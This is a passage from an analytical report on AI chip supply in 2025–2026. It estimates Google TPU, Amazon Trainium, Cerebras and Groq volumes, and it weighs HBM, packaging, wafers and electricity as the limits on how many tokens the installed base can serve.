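This doubling followed a slow first half. The 1 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter barely exceeded Google's total for the last quarter of 2025. Meanwhile, according to Epoch, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, worldwide sales would have reached about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. Broadcom's TPUs would be 22% of that, the same share Google had at the end of 2025. Google's actual share may be higher, since Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) names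 MediaTek as a second partner on Ironwood, and the 22% excludes any TPUs supplied through MediaTek.

#### Shares by power

Between January and September 2024, the TPUs Google bought had 29% of the rated power of the GPUs Nvidia sold, but only 21% of their computing capacity. Most of the TPUs were v5e chips, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than an H100. Ironwood, a newer TPU, does more than an H100. At about 1 kW per chip, it provides 2.3 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, compared with about 1.8 for a B300.

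The third quarter's 800,000 TPUs would therefore have a rated power of around 0.8 GW. Epoch estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so these would need about 1.6 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a worldwide total of over 10 GW in January, which covers the chips alone if it follows Epoch's usual definition.

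#### What H100-equivalents leave out

Epoch AI notes that these conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. They don't account for memory bandwidth, which decode depends on, or for FP4. A B300 and an Ironwood count almost the same, at about 2.5 and 2.3, although the B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 and the Ironwood gains no speed from it. The table therefore overstates Google's share of the capacity for models that run well in FP4.

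### How Epoch estimates TPU and Trainium numbers

Google doesn't publish its TPU volumes. Broadcom handles the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* works backward from Broadcom's revenue:

number of TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom processors × Google's part of that share ÷ average price

In Broadcom's 2025 financial year, custom processors made up about 65% of the revenue of about $20 billion, or $13 billion. Epoch attributes around $12 billion of that to Google. To estimate the price of a chip, Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's profit. An Ironwood costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. At a gross margin of 60%, it would sell for $11,500 to $13,750, and Epoch's median estimate is $12,000.

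The estimated number of chips depends heavily on their assumed price. One research firm put Ironwood at $8,000, a price at which the same revenue would buy 50% more chips. The mix of generations also matters, because an Ironwood has about 2.5 times the computing power of a v6e. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch revised its assumptions in January 2026, mostly to allow for faster changes of generation, and this raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

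The estimate for the third quarter of 2026 fits Broadcom's accounts. At $12,000 each, 800,000 chips would cost $9.6 billion. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says Broadcom forecasts $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its fourth financial quarter, which overlaps with the third calendar quarter. If custom processors are still 65% of that revenue, they would bring in about $14 billion, enough to cover the $9.6 billion and leave several billion for the chips Broadcom makes for Meta and OpenAI.

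#### A large correction for Trainium2

Epoch is least confident in its Trainium figures. In early January 2026, it estimated from data-center evidence that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but the next month Amazon disclosed that only 1.4 million had "landed".

Epoch's method shows how such an error can arise. Satellite images and company statements suggested about 1.03 million chips at two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch assumed that these sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all of them. With the middle of each range, the total is

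1.03 million ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 = 1.8 million.

Epoch's simulation puts the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The true number is near the bottom of that range, so the two sites probably hold most of the chips.

The corrected total still leaves out Trainium3. A Morgan Stanley forecast from February 2025 predicted that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year. If TSMC did, those chips would add about 230,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Amazon's whole total for the last quarter of 2025.

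Even Epoch's GPU counts, which are its most reliable, have noticeable errors. Its model estimates 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, while Nvidia reported 3 million. For most chips, Epoch's 90% range runs from about two-thirds of the estimate to one and a half times it. Google's gain on Nvidia since 2023 is large enough that errors of that size wouldn't change the trend if they stay roughly constant over time. A change of two or three percentage points in any company's share is too small to be meaningful given these errors.

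### Meta, Cerebras and Groq

Epoch doesn't count these three companies' chips. It thinks all the designers it omits together have less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, and a few rough calculations suggest these three have far less than that.

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. Epoch believes most were from the first two generations. A second-generation chip does about 0.35 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, less than a fifth of an H100's speed, so half a million of them would equal about 90,000 H100s. That is under half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

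There is no public count of installed Cerebras systems, but the company's 750 MW contract with OpenAI, enough for at most 30,000 CS-3 systems, indicates the scale. Each system's wafer matches about eight H100s in dense 16-bit speed, so the whole order equals at most about 240,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped TPUs with eight times that computing power in a single quarter. This comparison understates the wafers' value for fast decode, but it fairly shows how little they add to the world's total computing power.

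Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products was $111 billion in nine months of that year. Nvidia's production of the Groq 3 LPX should increase the scale of the business, but the racks entered full production only in August.

### Delivered, ordered and announced

Epoch AI counts chips when a supplier delivers them, which can be months before they are in use. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Similarly, Broadcom had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i by early September, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, but the chip was still not generally available in mid-November.

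Orders run much further ahead. The table lists the main ones, some of which overlap.

| Customer and chip | Size | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, TPU | About 1 million chips | October 2025 | Ordered, deliveries under way |
| OpenAI, Cerebras | 750 MW | January 2026 | Ordered |
| Anthropic, TPU | About 3.5 GW, starting in 2027 | April 2026 | Ordered, with conditions |
| Anthropic, Trainium | Several GW, with 1 GW online in 2026 | April 2026 | Ordered |
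| OpenAI and Anthropic, through Broadcom | Over 20 GW by the end of 2028 | September 2026 | Announced, first chips shipping |
| OpenAI, TPU | – | October 2026 | Announced |

In its first TPU order, Anthropic agreed to buy around 400,000 chips and rent 600,000 from Google. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic called its 3.5 GW agreement with the two companies its biggest compute commitment yet. If the chips use half of that power and need 1 kW each, the agreement would cover 1.75 million Ironwood TPUs, or about 4 million H100-equivalents. At its third-quarter rate, Broadcom would supply that many in six months. Newer TPUs should provide more computing power for the same electricity.

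Anthropic's 3.5 GW depends on its continued commercial success, according to a Broadcom securities filing described in Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*. Anthropic seems likely to meet that condition for now, since its annualized revenue had more than tripled in a few months, to over $30 billion. The condition would matter in a downturn, when Anthropic would have the least use for the chips.

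By the same arithmetic, the 20 GW would provide around 23 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance it. As of September, they had closed one tranche of $35 billion, for 1 GW that Anthropic was already deploying. The other 19 GW should count as an ambition until it is financed.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that within two days in late October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, and Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing showed roughly $400 billion of compute commitments tied to TPUs. At $35 billion per gigawatt, $400 billion would pay for about 11 GW. The real capacity is probably smaller, because some of the money will likely go to rent and electricity over many years.

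Meta's plans are harder to quantify. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that Meta's custom chips, due for deployment into 2027, were ramping up. Because Meta is also a TPU customer, a rise in its demand for specialized chips could appear in Google's numbers instead of its own.

TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) describes a target that would require Google to increase production considerably. Nine more quarters at the third-quarter rate, through the end of 2028, would yield only about 7 million chips.

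### Who can program the chips

A company that buys tokens from Cerebras or Google never has to deal with the hardware. One that wants to run its own model on rented or purchased chips needs software for them. The largest labs have a big advantage because their engineers write low-level kernels for each type of chip they use. For example, Google had separated prefill and decode on its own TPUs for years, but in September Ibarra and colleagues found that outside users still had no fully optimized way to do it.

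Small software details can determine whether a chip is competitive. In a mixture-of-experts model, each TPU needs two small lists: the experts selected for each token and the weight given to each expert. The software for outside users originally fetched these lists in separate operations. Google's engineers combined the operations, which saved about 80 microseconds per layer on DeepSeek-V3, or 4.64 milliseconds over 58 layers. At 100 tokens per second without speculative decoding, a whole step can take at most 10 milliseconds.

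Most other companies rely on open-source software. Developers usually write models in PyTorch and run them with vLLM or SGLang, two programs that group requests into batches and manage the KV cache. The volunteers and companies that maintain these programs concentrate on Nvidia. A new open-weight model usually runs well on Nvidia's GPUs and passably on AMD's on the day of its release, but customers have had to wait for TPU support.

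#### TorchTPU

Until now, outside users have reached the TPU through JAX, Google's own programming library. vLLM uses a translation layer called TorchAX, which makes JAX arrays look like PyTorch ones and replaces each PyTorch operation the model calls with one or more JAX operations. JAX then passes the program to XLA, the TPU's compiler. The KV cache complicates this because it changes at every step, and JAX can compile only functions that list everything they read and change. vLLM therefore has to pass the whole cache in and out explicitly. SGLang avoided the translation by building a separate JAX version of its program, which then needed its own maintenance.

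TorchTPU removes JAX from the main route. It registers the TPU with PyTorch as a device in its own right, as a GPU is:

1. A developer moves the model to the TPU with a single PyTorch command.
2. PyTorch can run each operation at once, which makes errors easier to find, or record the whole model as a graph.
3. TorchTPU converts the graph to StableHLO, a standard format for such programs.
4. XLA compiles it for the TPU.

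Because the model now looks like any other PyTorch program, vLLM and SGLang can reuse much of their existing GPU scheduling and model code. Ibarra and colleagues think the maintainers of both projects may soon add TPUs to the hardware they support on a model's release day.

Even with TorchTPU, the chip doesn't behave like a GPU, and the fastest programs will still need kernels written for its large matrix arrays, although engineers can carry over most of those from the older software. There is also some reason for caution, because when Google's team introduced the JAX-based system in vLLM, it made the same promise that PyTorch models would run fast without code changes.

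Google publicly described TorchTPU in April in *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026). It was still in private testing in September, when Ibarra and colleagues expected an open-source release around the PyTorch Conference, scheduled for October 20–21 (PyTorch, 2026). It is unclear whether Google released it then. The November benchmark results don't show that it did, because Inferact and RadixArk were already working with Google during the private test. Without a public release, the improved performance would be available only to Google's partners.

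#### Finding a chip to rent

Even with good software, companies can't use chips that other customers have already reserved. Amazon called Trainium2 "fully subscribed" in February, and Anthropic is its only large outside user. Anthropic is also the biggest outside customer for Google's TPUs. Oracle's decision to offer TPUs gives smaller companies a second possible source, but the large labs' orders take priority for much of the supply. For now, most companies benefit from specialized chips indirectly, by paying for Claude or Gemini.

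### How much of the installed base serves models

No one publishes a worldwide split of computing power between training and inference. The best evidence is from OpenAI, which used about half of its computing power for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and training took the larger share.

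Epoch estimates that the five largest AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

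If all five leading labs divided their computing power as OpenAI did, about 3.1 million H100-equivalents served their models. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own hardware, which Epoch thinks could add as much as 5% of the world's AI computing power. With 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, serving the leading labs' models took roughly 20–30% of that total.

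The other half or more of the installed base is harder to divide. It includes chips used for university research, for recommendation systems, and by companies running open-weight models. If 40–70% of it runs finished models, which is only a guess, then inference of every kind uses about 45–60% of the total. The share that serves language models must be lower, because recommendation systems don't produce tokens.

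The split between training and inference is even less certain for specialized chips alone. SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic would use its million TPUs mainly for training. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which includes both Gemini requests from companies and chips that customers rent for any purpose. The split can't be inferred from the type of chip either, since Epoch classes Ironwood as training-focused, yet it has done well in inference tests. Only the chips from Cerebras and Groq and OpenAI's Jalapeño are dedicated to serving in practice, and they make up a very small part of the installed base.

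## Whether a specialized chip adds to supply or takes a GPU's place

Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Without Google's orders, TSMC and the memory makers could have used much of the same manufacturing capacity to make GPUs. The net gain in serving capacity is therefore the output of the TPUs minus what the displaced GPUs would have produced.

### The test

When one input is scarce and the others are plentiful, the scarce one sets the total:

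total tokens = supply of the scarce input × tokens per unit of it

Switching vendors doesn't change the supply. It raises the total only if the new chip produces more tokens from each unit of the scarce input, or doesn't need that input at all. The same test works for a single chip:

GPUs displaced = scarce input in the new chip ÷ scarce input in one GPU

The chip adds to the total if it produces more tokens than the GPUs it displaces.

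An Ironwood TPU has 192 GB of HBM and an Nvidia B300 has 288 GB, so when HBM is scarce, each Ironwood displaces two-thirds of a B300. In the September test on Qwen3.5 at 20 tokens per second per user, an Ironwood produced 1.05 times as many tokens as a B300, so it would add a net 0.38 of a B300's output. If HBM were plentiful but places on a packaging line were scarce, and each chip needed one place, an Ironwood would displace a whole B300 and add only 0.05. At 100 tokens per second per user, an Ironwood produced 0.82 times as many tokens as a B300, so it would add 0.15 if HBM were scarce and subtract 0.18 if packaging were.

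Several inputs can also be scarce at once. A chip that uses a lot of silicon but no HBM can then be worth making even if it produces few tokens per wafer, as long as some wafers would otherwise sit unused until memory was available.

### Packaging and memory in 2025

Most AI chips need dies from an advanced manufacturing process, stacks of HBM, and a packaging step that joins them on one base, most often TSMC's CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the dies from 3- to 5-nanometer processes. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production. Its fuller dataset gives slightly lower figures of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for dies.

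The packaging share is better evidence of a shortage than the HBM share. Epoch measures packaging use against TSMC's capacity, so a share near 100% means the lines were full. The four designers used 98% of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83–86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded. For HBM, Epoch measures purchases against total sales. AI chips are almost the only use for HBM, so AI chip designers would buy nearly all of it even in a glut. US export controls that cut off Chinese buyers also caused part of the rise in the four designers' share of HBM, from 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025.

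The behavior of buyers and sellers is better evidence of an HBM shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three major suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Logic was easier to get because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers.

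Packaging was therefore the scarcest input until early 2025, and HBM was for the rest of the year.

### Wafers, memory and packaging in late 2026

#### Logic wafers

In 2025, Google's Ironwood and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs competed for memory and packaging but not for the same logic wafers. Ironwood used TSMC's 3-nanometer process, while Blackwell and Google's older TPU v6e each used a version of the 5-nanometer process. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs now compete with TPUs for 3-nanometer wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists both as users of that process, along with Trainium3, Meta's MTIA, most of AMD's newest accelerators, and Nvidia's new server processors and network switches.

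A March estimate put AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometer output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The growing share leaves less for AI companies to take from other buyers. Buying every remaining 3-nanometer wafer would give them about two-thirds more wafers than estimated in 2026, but only 16% more in 2027.

TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported in June that 160,000–175,000 wafers a month were not enough to meet demand. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to the 3-nanometer process and building new factories. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's October earnings call, TSMC plans to start volume production at a new factory in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of that year. It plans to follow with another factory in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028.

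#### Packaging

Sources disagree about how tight packaging capacity is. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that CoWoS was tight but easing, and that TSMC had no reason to build more of it than its wafer supply could use. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. Wei's statement is more recent and comes from the company that runs the lines, so packaging was probably still a limit in mid-2026. The shortage may ease again, since Epoch AI estimates CoWoS capacity at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026.

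#### Memory

The HBM shortage has the strongest evidence and is expected to last the longest. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as the company can ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Han's *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026) reports that memory makers across the industry had agreed on much of the allocation for 2027 by August.

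Requests can exaggerate a shortage, though. 박 (2026), in *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?*, gives estimates from the brokerage Meritz of how much HBM four companies want in 2028:

| Company | HBM wanted in 2028, billion gigabits |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | 35–40 |
| Nvidia | 30 |
| Google | 20 |
| AMD | 10 |
| Total | 95–100 |
| Forecast size of the whole market | about 55 |

The requests total 1.7 to 1.8 times the forecast market. But Broadcom makes most of Google's TPUs, so its request may include some or all of the memory Google also asked for. Without Google's 20 billion, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Buyers who expect rationing also have a reason to ask for more than they need. Wei, who faces the same problem with wafer orders, joked in July that "all the truth together is not a truth" even though every customer tells the truth.

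Even the lower total is well above the forecast supply. The table also shows that Broadcom, which mainly makes specialized chips, wants more HBM than Nvidia does. TPUs and other custom chips are among the main causes of the competition for memory.

#### Electricity

The evidence that electricity is scarce now is weaker. TSMC sent its own staff to check construction and power supply at US data centers, and Wei said in October that the results were good, according to 张. TSMC has an interest in saying so, because it sells more chips if customers expect to be able to power them, but it also loses if customers store its chips and then cancel later orders. Ganglani reports that investors were worried about delays in data center construction. An individual company can run out of power before it runs out of chips, but in late 2026 the industry as a whole seems shorter of memory and advanced silicon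 than of electricity.

### What each chip needs

The table lists the scarce inputs for each design. A dash means that the sources give no figure.

| Chip | Process for the main dies | HBM | Advanced packaging | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | TSMC 5 nm family | 288 GB | CoWoS | 1.4 kW |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC 3 nm | 288 GB | CoWoS | 1.8–2.3 kW |
| Google Ironwood | TSMC 3 nm | 192 GB | CoWoS | about 1 kW |
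| Google TPU 8i | TSMC 3 nm | 288 GB | Yes | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | TSMC 3 nm | 144 GB | Yes | – |
| Meta's newer MTIA | TSMC 3 nm | Yes | Yes | – |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 3 nm | Yes | Yes | 0.7 kW |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | TSMC 5 nm | None | None | 25 kW |
| Groq 3 LPU | Samsung 4 nm | None | None | – |

Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI need the same inputs as Nvidia, mostly from the same suppliers, with packaging the main exception. Chiam and colleagues report that some TPUs and Trainium chips are starting to use EMIB, an Intel process that can replace CoWoS. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) also presents EMIB as an alternative to TSMC's limited capacity. Each TPU that Intel packages leaves room on TSMC's lines for another chip. Wei welcomed the competition for this reason, since TSMC earns more from making wafers than from packaging them. But the extra room helps only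 while packaging is the limit, because a chip that can't get HBM can't be completed even if a packaging line is free.

### Tokens per gigabyte of HBM

The September test allows a direct comparison with Blackwell for the case where HBM is scarce. The figures below are tokens per second, input plus output, per gigabyte of HBM on the chip.

| Chip | At 20 tokens/s per user | At 100 tokens/s per user |
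|---|---|---|
| Ironwood (192 GB) | 48.8 | 9.7 |
| B200 (192 GB) | 46.4 | 11.3 |
| B300 (288 GB) | 31.0 | 7.9 |

Ironwood and the B200 both do much better than the B300. The test used fairly short prompts, which made little use of the B300's extra memory. The amount of memory on a chip mattered far more here than whether the chip was a GPU or a TPU. Long agent conversations would use the extra memory, and the gap would shrink.

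No published test compares Ironwood and Rubin on the same work, so the next table uses memory bandwidth as a rough guide to decode speed. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and HBM4, the version in Rubin, nearly four times as much. To account for this, the last column divides each chip's bandwidth by the amount of ordinary DRAM that the memory maker could have produced instead of the chip's HBM.

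| Chip | Bandwidth per GB of HBM, GB/s | Bandwidth per GB of ordinary DRAM forgone, GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 28 | 9 |
| TPU 8i | 30 | 10 |
| Trainium3 | 34 | 11 |
| Ironwood | 39 | 13 |
| B200 | 42 | 14 |
| Rubin | 76 | 19 |

Rubin gets about twice as much bandwidth from each gigabyte of memory as Ironwood, or about 1.5 times as much after the adjustment for wafers. If memory makers could freely choose which chip to supply, every memory stack that went to an Ironwood or a TPU 8i instead of a Rubin would reduce the world's decode capacity.

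Memory suppliers can't freely choose which memory to make, because HBM4 is hard to make at the speed Nvidia wants. Chiam and colleagues report that Micron had fallen behind on it, and Nexithon says Nvidia lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13% so that more of the suppliers' output would qualify. (If the cut applies to the advertised 22 TB/s, Rubin has about 19 TB/s, and its adjusted lead over Ironwood shrinks to about 1.3 times.) A TPU that uses the older HBM3E can take memory that doesn't meet Rubin's requirements, so it competes less directly with Rubin and adds more to the total than the table suggests. This will matter less as suppliers get better at making HBM4 and more custom chips adopt it, as Jalapeño already has.

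### Tokens per 3-nanometer wafer

TSMC planned to use 437,000 3-nanometer wafers for smartphones in 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of them to AI could produce about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Ironwoods, which is 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 Ironwoods per wafer.

Both counts are low. A wafer fits about 27 GPUs of Blackwell's size before any are lost to defects, and Rubin also consists mainly of two very large dies. The estimate may include the server processors and network chips used with each accelerator, many of which are made on the same process. The ratio between the two chips is probably more reliable than either count.

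| From one 3-nanometer wafer | Rubin | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6.4 | 13.7 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 141 TB/s (122 after the reported cut) | 101 TB/s |
| HBM needed | 1.8 TB | 2.6 TB |

A wafer used for Ironwoods provides 17–28% less bandwidth than one used for Rubins, and it needs more HBM. This is because Ironwood is an older design, not because it is a TPU. In 2027, when both chips will come from the same factories, continuing to make Ironwoods would lower total serving capacity unless their software uses the hardware much better than Rubin's does.

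Moving a wafer from phone processors to either AI chip adds more AI capacity than choosing one AI chip over the other. Moving memory from consumer devices to AI also adds capacity. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free about 28 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per gigabit, so memory makers could turn that into only 20–27% more HBM. A 10% cut, closer to what Chiam and colleagues expect, would yield about 8–11% more.

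### Cerebras and Groq

The SRAM chips most clearly add to supply when HBM is scarce, because they use none. Cerebras also avoids the shortage of 3-nanometer wafers by using TSMC's 5-nanometer process. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production, so making wafers for Cerebras may slightly reduce 3-nanometer output. But the number of wafers is tiny, since OpenAI's 750 MW order needs at most 30,000 over several years, while Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of 5-nanometer wafers at about 2.4 million in 2025 alone.

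How much these wafers add depends mainly on how many of them share a model. In the earlier Kimi K2.6 example, 12 wafers can process 100 short requests at once, each at 981 tokens per second, for a total of about 98,000 tokens per second. Divided into 2,500 such groups, OpenAI's whole order would match the output of 613 GB200 racks, which contain about 44,000 GPUs. In groups of 24, each able to hold 2,100 requests, the order could in principle match about 460,000 GPUs. The wafers would have to keep the same speed for every user while running at nearly three quarters of their maximum arithmetic rate, so the real number is probably well below 460,000. The wafer figures also leave out prefill, which the GPU estimate includes.

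Even the higher number is little more than half of the TPUs Broadcom ships in a quarter, so although Cerebras's chips add to supply when HBM is the limit, they add little at the current scale. Their users also get much faster answers, which a count of tokens doesn't measure.

#### The ordinary DRAM in a Cerebras system

The memory shortage still partly affects Cerebras. Each CS-3 comes with 6 TB of DDR5, which is why Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of its cost when memory prices rose. HBM and DDR5 draw on the same supply of DRAM wafers, so a Cerebras system can be compared with a GPU rack by how much of that supply each uses.

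Twelve CS-3s have 72 TB of DDR5. A GB200 NVL72 has 13.4 TB of HBM, which takes as much wafer capacity as about 40 TB of ordinary DRAM. Its 36 server processors have another 18 TB, bringing the rack's total to the equivalent of about 59 TB. The twelve CS-3s use about a fifth more DRAM wafer capacity than the rack and produce a quarter as many tokens. CS-3s running at full speed in a group of 24 would produce about twice as many tokens as the rack per unit of DRAM wafer capacity.

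DDR5 stores the caches of waiting sessions, so an operator with short requests could install much less of it. DDR5 also doesn't need the stacking lines that HBM does, and Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, describes both those lines and the wafers as bottlenecks. So Cerebras avoids the tightest part of the memory shortage, but a large installation for coding agents would still take DRAM that someone else could have used.

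#### Samsung's production of the LPU

Samsung Foundry makes Groq's LPU with a 4-nanometer process called SF4X, according to SamMobile (2026), and The Asia Business Daily's *After Joining Hands with Samsung, Will the Game Change?* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang confirmed the choice of Samsung. The LPU therefore doesn't need TSMC's wafers or packaging lines. It also doesn't need HBM. xpu.pub notes that the chip doesn't use ordinary DRAM either, although Nvidia's LPX trays have up to 384 GB of it for every eight chips, or about 12 TB in a full rack.

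The LPU would be the clearest example of added supply if it worked alone. But Nvidia sells the LPX as an extension of Vera Rubin racks and says the GPUs and LPUs jointly compute every layer of the model. Each LPX installation therefore depends on Rubin GPUs, which need all of the scarce inputs.

An LPX still adds to the total if it increases the output of those GPUs. When HBM is the limit, any gain helps, even the factor of at most 1.2 estimated earlier for a large batch. But when electricity is the limit, a gain that small would not make up for the quarter of a site's power that the LPUs use.

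### Do more customers lead to more factories?

The calculations so far treat the supply of wafers and memory as fixed, which is roughly true through 2027 but not through 2030. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC needs new cleanrooms before it can install more equipment. Kim Sun-woo, the Meritz analyst behind the HBM estimates, expects investment made now to raise memory output only from mid-2028 or later. Orders for specialized chips could therefore increase supply before 2030 if they prompt manufacturers to build more capacity.

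Manufacturers are adding capacity. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion in July, and in October it added the latest Tainan factory because of customer demand. SK Hynix will spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity this year, a third more than in 2025, and the number of customers with long-term contracts rose from 10 to 14 in one quarter.

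But neither company seems to lack the money to expand. SK Hynix made 83.3 trillion won of operating profit in the third quarter, twice its minimum spending on capacity for the whole year, and it plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. TSMC had about $126 billion in cash and securities. Customers who offer to finance production lines are therefore probably doing so more to secure a place in the queue than to fund factories the suppliers couldn't afford.

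Manufacturers need confidence that demand will last. A memory maker with several large buyers takes less risk than one that depends on Nvidia, because its factory stays useful if one buyer's chip fails. Google and Amazon can also promise to take chips for their own data centers. This may well have encouraged some investment, although no one has measured how much.

Specialized chips' contribution to supply is much smaller than their share of orders. TSMC plans its capacity partly by asking the cloud companies, its customers' customers, how much computing they expect to need. If Google plans to fill a data center, the demand for TSMC is the same whether it uses TPUs or GPUs. Specialized chips lead to more factories only if someone orders computing that they wouldn't have bought from Nvidia, for instance because the lower price makes a new service worth running.

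### Where the savings go

A buyer who saves money on TPUs can spend it on more TPUs, so cheaper chips should let a fixed budget produce more tokens. This works for one company, but it works for the whole industry only if there are more chips to buy. In March, Chiam and colleagues found that the largest cloud companies would have spent even more if they could have got the chips. If Anthropic uses its savings to buy another 10,000 TPUs when supply is this limited, another customer gets fewer chips.

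Much of the money that buyers save by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin could also go toward memory makers' margins. Sean reports TrendForce's forecast that the average price of HBM will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. That would raise the price of the 192 GB in an Ironwood from about $2,600 to $5,700. The $3,100 difference is more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost to make the whole chip. SK Hynix, which makes HBM, keeps 80% of its revenue as operating profit.

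Higher HBM prices can add some AI capacity. Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary DRAM had become at least about as profitable as HBM, which removed suppliers' reason to convert more lines to HBM. A large rise in HBM prices restores that reason, so more HBM becomes available and less DRAM is left for people who buy phones and computers. But the price would probably rise in a shortage of this size even if Nvidia were the only buyer, so specialized chips account for only part of the extra memory.

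TSMC, by contrast, was reportedly planning to charge up to 15% more for 3-nanometer wafers in the second half of 2026, which would add only about $200 to the cost of an Ironwood. Wei said customers couldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase, and that TSMC works with them to balance the supply of wafers between CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. When wafers are rationed this way, a buyer who saves money by choosing a cheaper chip can't use the savings to get more wafers.

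Money could become the limit on serving capacity if investors lose confidence. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly over fears that AI spending would slow. In a downturn, factories would have spare capacity and buyers would have tight budgets, so the number of tokens served would depend on tokens per dollar. Ironwood would then increase that number, because its lower price gave it 1.2 to 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200 in September's test. This price advantage would matter most in a weak market, although buyers would order fewer chips overall.

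### When electricity is the limit

If the new factories of 2027 and 2028 relieve the shortage of silicon faster than utilities can connect data centers, electricity will become the scarce input. Every chip needs electricity, so no design can avoid this limit the way Cerebras and Groq avoid the limit on HBM.

The ranking of the chips would change. A well-designed specialized chip produces roughly one to two times as many tokens per watt as a GPU of the same generation in ordinary serving, so a site could serve more tokens by choosing one. Jalapeño has the strongest case for increasing output, although its lead over Rubin is uncertain. Ironwood would serve only slightly more than Blackwell and less than Rubin, which has more bandwidth per watt.

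If electricity is the limit rather than HBM, Cerebras wafers would reduce the total number of tokens served. In the earlier Kimi example, a group of 12 wafers produced about a fourteenth as many tokens per joule as GB200 GPUs, though at a much higher speed for each user. Running OpenAI's 750 MW of wafers in such small groups would produce only as many tokens as GPUs drawing about 53 MW. Using wafers this way makes sense for an operator short of HBM, but for one short of electricity it makes sense only if customers pay enough for the speed.

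## What specialized chips do to projections of serving capacity

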